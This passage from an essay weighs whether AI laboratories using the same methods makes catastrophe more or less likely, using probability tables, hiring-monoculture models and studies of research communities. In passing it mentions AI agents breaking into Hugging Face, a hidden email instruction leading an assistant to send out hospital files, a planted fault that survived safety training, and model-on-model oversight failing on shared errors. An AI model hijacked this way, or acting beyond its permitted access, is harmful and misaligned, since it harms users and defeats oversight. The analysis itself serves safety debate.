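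All these developers kept the rest of the common recipe: web text, matrix multiplication on standard chips and the usual benchmarks.

### What separation costs

These cases and earlier ones suggest six ways for a laboratory to stay separate, each with a price:

| Means | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | SSI publishes no research | Outsiders cannot find its mistakes or build on its work |
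| Limits on hiring | DeepMind's British non-competes | Up to a year's pay for people who do no work |
| Own data | Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books | Millions of dollars, for books that rivals can also buy |
| Own tests | Developers wrote 36 of the benchmarks they cited in 2025 | Customers cannot easily compare models |
| Other hardware | Huawei trained Pangu on its own chips | Years of work on chips and software |
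| Patient funding | SSI and AMI Labs | Investors take a large stake and eventually want a product |

Secrecy also creates problems for everyone else. OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage. Secrecy is also hard to maintain without money. To get the computers it wanted, SSI had to show its research to a chip maker that supplies most of its competitors.

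A laboratory that trains its own recruits instead of hiring from rivals brings in fewer of their habits, but it also learns less about which experiments have already failed. Its rivals can still hire its staff. For example, Meta recruited Daniel Gross from SSI in 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab lost several founders to larger companies.

The clearest example of a different approach slowing a laboratory down involves hardware. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia's for training, which delayed the model. Huawei finished large models on the same family of chips, but it makes the chips and could assign its own engineers to the problems.

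Investors are willing to fund laboratories that have no product yet. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion between them over two years. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product. Yet the money often comes from companies that already supply or own competing laboratories, so a laboratory can go years without customers and still depend on an investor that does business with its rivals. Singh reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion of the $8 billion total in SSI, though Globes puts the total at $7 billion.

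Google has kept more of these means of staying different than any other company with a leading model on the market. It designs its own chips, has YouTube's videos and a large collection of scanned books, pays for research out of its other businesses, delays some papers and enforces non-competes in Britain. Yet Gemini is a transformer that competes for the same customers on many of the same benchmarks, and Google also rents its chips to Anthropic. In Spiro's forecasting test, Gemini's errors correlated with those of GPT-4o and Claude almost as closely as those two models' errors correlated with each other. One older model is a poor test of a whole company, but there is no sign here that Google's resources gave it much independence.

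SSI may have gone further than Google in some respects, since it has secrecy, patient funding and no need to compete on public benchmarks. Until it releases a model, outsiders can't test it on the cases where other laboratories' models fail.

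## When is sameness among laboratories a danger, and when a protection?

If SSI does have its own method, the public could be safer or less safe as a result. Suppose that four laboratories each build a powerful system, and that any one method has a 10% chance of failing badly. If all four use the same method, and it fails for all of them or for none, the chance of harm is 10%, regardless of how many failures it takes to cause harm. If they use four methods that fail independently, the chance of harm is about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) when one failure is enough to cause it, but only 0.01% (0.1⁴) when all four must fail.

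| Failures needed to cause the harm | One shared method | Four independent methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 10% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.01% |

The average number of failures is 0.4 in both columns. If each failure did separate damage, such as giving one company's customers bad translations, sameness would make the failures happen together without changing the expected total damage.

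In this example, independent methods are safer from the second row down, but that depends on each method's 10% chance of failing. If the chance were 30%, at least two of four independent methods would fail 35% of the time, so a shared method would be slightly safer even against a harm that required two failures.

Real laboratories share only some of their methods. Suppose about half of each laboratory's 10% risk comes from a flaw in something they all use, and the rest from flaws of its own. Compared with full independence, the chance that at least one fails drops from 34% to about 23%, but the chance that all four fail rises from 0.01% to about 5%. Partial sameness therefore makes a joint failure about 500 times as likely, and it brings less than half the benefit of full sameness when a single failure is enough to cause the harm.

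### The argument that sameness is lucky

One contributor to an online AI safety forum has argued that the world is lucky that laboratories build AI in much the same way. They share an architecture, a training objective, a source of text and even a product, the public chatbot. The contributor gives two advantages, the main one coming from the top row of the table. If a single dangerous system could cause human extinction, four laboratories that share a method run one risk between them, rather than the four they would run with different methods.

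The contributor concludes from this that secrecy has a drawback, because laboratories that can't read one another's work develop more different methods. The contributor also thinks a laboratory that is behind but does unusual research may add more risk than a leader that does the usual kind, and so worried more about DeepMind than about OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepMind is probably less of an exception now, since its staff describe it as organised around Gemini. The contributor had also feared that xAI would build something specialised for science and mathematics, and was relieved when it made a chatbot.

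The other advantage is that safety researchers have only one kind of system to study. Researchers who study what the numbers inside a network represent can develop their tools for transformers and use them on almost every leading model. Warnings also apply across laboratories. When researchers found in 2024 that the usual safety training could not remove a fault they had planted in a model, every laboratory that relied on such training had reason to take notice.

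This second advantage could lower the 10% chance of failure. If concentrating all safety research on one method halved that chance, every figure in the shared column would fall to 5%. That would be about the same as the risk with independent methods for a harm that requires two failures, but still 500 times as high for a harm that requires four.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that laboratories with the same method succeed or fail together. Two laboratories can use the same method and still differ in their data, their safeguards and how carefully they run their tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an environment that OpenAI had set up, and another company with similar models could have set up a better one. Sharing a method may remove some of the separate chances of disaster, but each laboratory can still make its own mistakes.

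### How many failures do real harms take?

A person who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that has the knowledge and will share it, and can try them all. Protection against this kind of misuse therefore depends on the weakest set of safeguards. Suppose three laboratories each have a 2% chance of leaving a serious gap and a fourth has a 20% chance. If the gaps are independent, the chance of at least one is about 25%. Bringing the fourth laboratory down to 2%, by whatever method, cuts this to about 8%. This kind of misuse is therefore a good reason for common minimum standards but a much weaker one for common methods, since the laboratories would be no safer if they all copied the careless one.

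Sameness is a danger when attackers can exploit the same flaw in every model. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email could make one company's assistant send out a hospital's files. The hospital could switch to another company's assistant while the first company repaired the fault, but if the instruction worked on all of them, it would have no safe alternative. As a precedent from finance, Kleinberg and Raghavan quote two legal scholars who blamed the failure of credit assessment in the last financial crisis partly on lenders' converging methods. Similarity also lets one repair serve everyone, so the outcome depends a good deal on whether attackers or defenders find the flaw first.

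When one model checks another's work, an error gets through only if both models fail. Researchers have found that models from different laboratories make some of the same mistakes, which weakens this kind of oversight. Layered safety techniques also protect less well when they share weaknesses.

When two models review the same work, sameness reduces false alarms. If each model wrongly objects to 10% of good work, and one objection is enough to stop the work, independent models stop 19% of it and identical ones stop 10%. A hospital would probably accept the extra delays from independent models to avoid a wrong dose, but a company that uses AI to sort routine email might not.

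### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Sharing can also do harm when nothing breaks down. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring from the same pool of candidates, and each picks the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own evaluator's ranking or buy one from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but it is the same for both firms.

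Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. The vendor ranks the outstanding one first 60% of the time, second 26% and third 14%. Each firm's own evaluator ranks her first 56% of the time, second 30% and third 14%. If both firms buy the vendor's ranking, they hire its top two candidates, so one of them gets her 86% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the firm that goes first hires her 56% of the time. In the other 44%, the second firm chooses between her and one ordinary candidate, and its evaluator prefers her 71% of the time:

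0.56 + 0.44 × 0.71 ≈ 0.87

The firms are slightly more likely to hire her when each uses its own, less accurate evaluator, because the second firm then judges the candidates independently. If both use the vendor and it ranks her third, neither hires her. Yet neither firm has a reason to go back to its own evaluator. If its rival uses the vendor, a firm has a 43% chance of hiring her with the vendor's ranking and a 42% chance with its own. If its rival uses an evaluator, the chances are 46% and 44%. Both firms therefore buy the ranking, and each has a marginally lower chance of hiring her than it would have without the vendor.

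The loss from sharing a ranking is often small, and sometimes there is none. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm did better with its competitor's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

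*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the loss is limited, for any number of firms and sources of advice. Once no firm can gain by changing its source, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

The proof starts with the candidates the firms would hire in the best arrangement. Firms that chose earlier may already have hired some of them. If those hires account for at least half of the best arrangement's value, the firms as a group already have that half. Otherwise, at least half is still available when each firm's turn comes. The firms could expect to get at least that much if each, on its own, switched to the source it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm can gain by switching, they must already be getting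 at least that much.

Kleinberg and colleagues find this reassuring, but in some cases the loss comes close to the full half that the guarantee allows. The guarantee also requires every source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The loss can grow without limit if nothing limits how badly sources break this rule. A ranking that systematically undervalues one kind of candidate breaks it, and people who worry about monoculture have this kind of shared error in mind. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that no candidate has negative value. If a bad hire can cost a firm more than he produces, as Kleinberg and Raghavan allow, a shared algorithm can turn an overall gain into an overall loss.

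These models describe the laboratories' customers better than they describe the laboratories themselves. Two firms can't hire the same person, so if they rank candidates identically, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the list. Laboratories don't compete for methods in this way, because any number of them can use the transformer at once. The closest they come is in choosing what to research, since being second to test an idea is usually worth less than being first to test another one.

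### The cost to discovery

Variety among laboratories makes a research breakthrough more likely, as the top row of the table shows. If four laboratories pursue different approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of producing a breakthrough, the chance of at least one is 34%, compared with 10% if all four pursue the same approach. One success may be enough for the whole field, because rivals can reproduce an advance within months.

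Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which groups of people searched for the best solution to a problem. Someone found it in 44.1% of trials when the members could not communicate, and in 33.3% when they all could. But the average score was lower without communication, because the other members could not learn from whoever had found the best solution.

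Communication can also lead a whole community to give up on a good idea. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, imagines four medical researchers with a familiar treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and only the two who think it more likely than not bother to test it. By bad luck, both get a result that had a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each such result changes a researcher's odds in the same way:

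new odds = old odds × 0.4 / 0.6

The most optimistic researcher starts with a probability of 66%, or odds of about 1.94. After both results her odds fall to 0.86, a probability of 46%, so she stops testing, and so does everyone else. Further work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so the mistake is permanent. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If she had seen only her own result, her probability would still have been about 56%, and she would have run another test.

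Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Groups in which each person saw only two neighbours' results settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. Among all possible networks of six people, four of the five most reliable would have split in two if any one link were removed.

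Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) repeated the simulations over a wider range of values in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that the advantage of sharing less depends heavily on Zollman's choice of numbers. In Zollman's version, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups gained little from sharing less even at 50.1%. A fully connected group of 100 reached the truth in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. When each of the 100 saw only two neighbours' results, the group always reached the truth but took 1,977 rounds.

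Sharing less therefore helps only when the question is hard, which happens when there are few researchers, each round produces little data, or the options are almost equally good. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies, such as researchers who keep testing the option that looks worse, or a rule that nobody abandons a theory before collecting enough data. Both let everyone use all the results. Their 2016 preprint had gone further and called reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

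A community can also stay divided for too long. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that either limited information or extreme initial beliefs can keep researchers exploring several options, but that when both are present, they never agree. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps scientists diverse can stop them from quickly adopting a theory that works.

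It is hard to say where frontier AI falls in this range. There are few laboratories and full-scale training runs are very expensive, so evidence about large models arrives slowly, as in Zollman's hard cases. But thousands of researchers test ideas on small models, and some differences between methods are large enough to see at once. MiniMax's return to full attention looks like the kind of setback that could put a whole field off an idea. So far it has not, because Alibaba was moving away from full attention at about the same time. Both companies could publish everything they learned without losing this protection, as long as at least one of them kept testing the idea.

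### One bad laboratory or one good one?

People who agree on the arithmetic still disagree about which row of the table describes a catastrophe. In an online debate about how many companies should build the most powerful systems, one side compared each project to a draw from an urn containing some "misaligned" systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend. That side argued that because destroying is easier than defending, one bad draw could be fatal no matter how many good ones came before it, so the world should make as few draws as possible.

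The other side answered that one good laboratory might save the rest. It could find a reliable safety method and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads models to seek power. Critics doubted that a company would give away something so valuable. The reply was that a single safe and profitable system would at least stop other laboratories from using the excuse that nobody could build one. The person who made this case thought one good laboratory matters more than one bad one at present levels of capability, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons of mass destruction.

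Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which prompted the debate, considers the extreme case of merging all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A single project would have no Western rivals to race against. It might also be harder to steal from, although thieves would have more reason to try. One participant in the debate used invented figures to show how a single project could still be safer. If hackers had a 50% chance of stealing from a single project and a 33% chance of stealing from each of three, they would have a 70% chance of stealing from at least one of the three.

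Forethought leans against a merger anyway, mainly because it would concentrate power in one organisation, a harm unrelated to how often systems fail. It calls the question very uncertain and thinks that how well the projects are run matters more than whether there is one or several. Someone can also oppose a merger without wanting as many projects as possible. The defender of the good laboratory later guessed that two projects would be better than either one or six.
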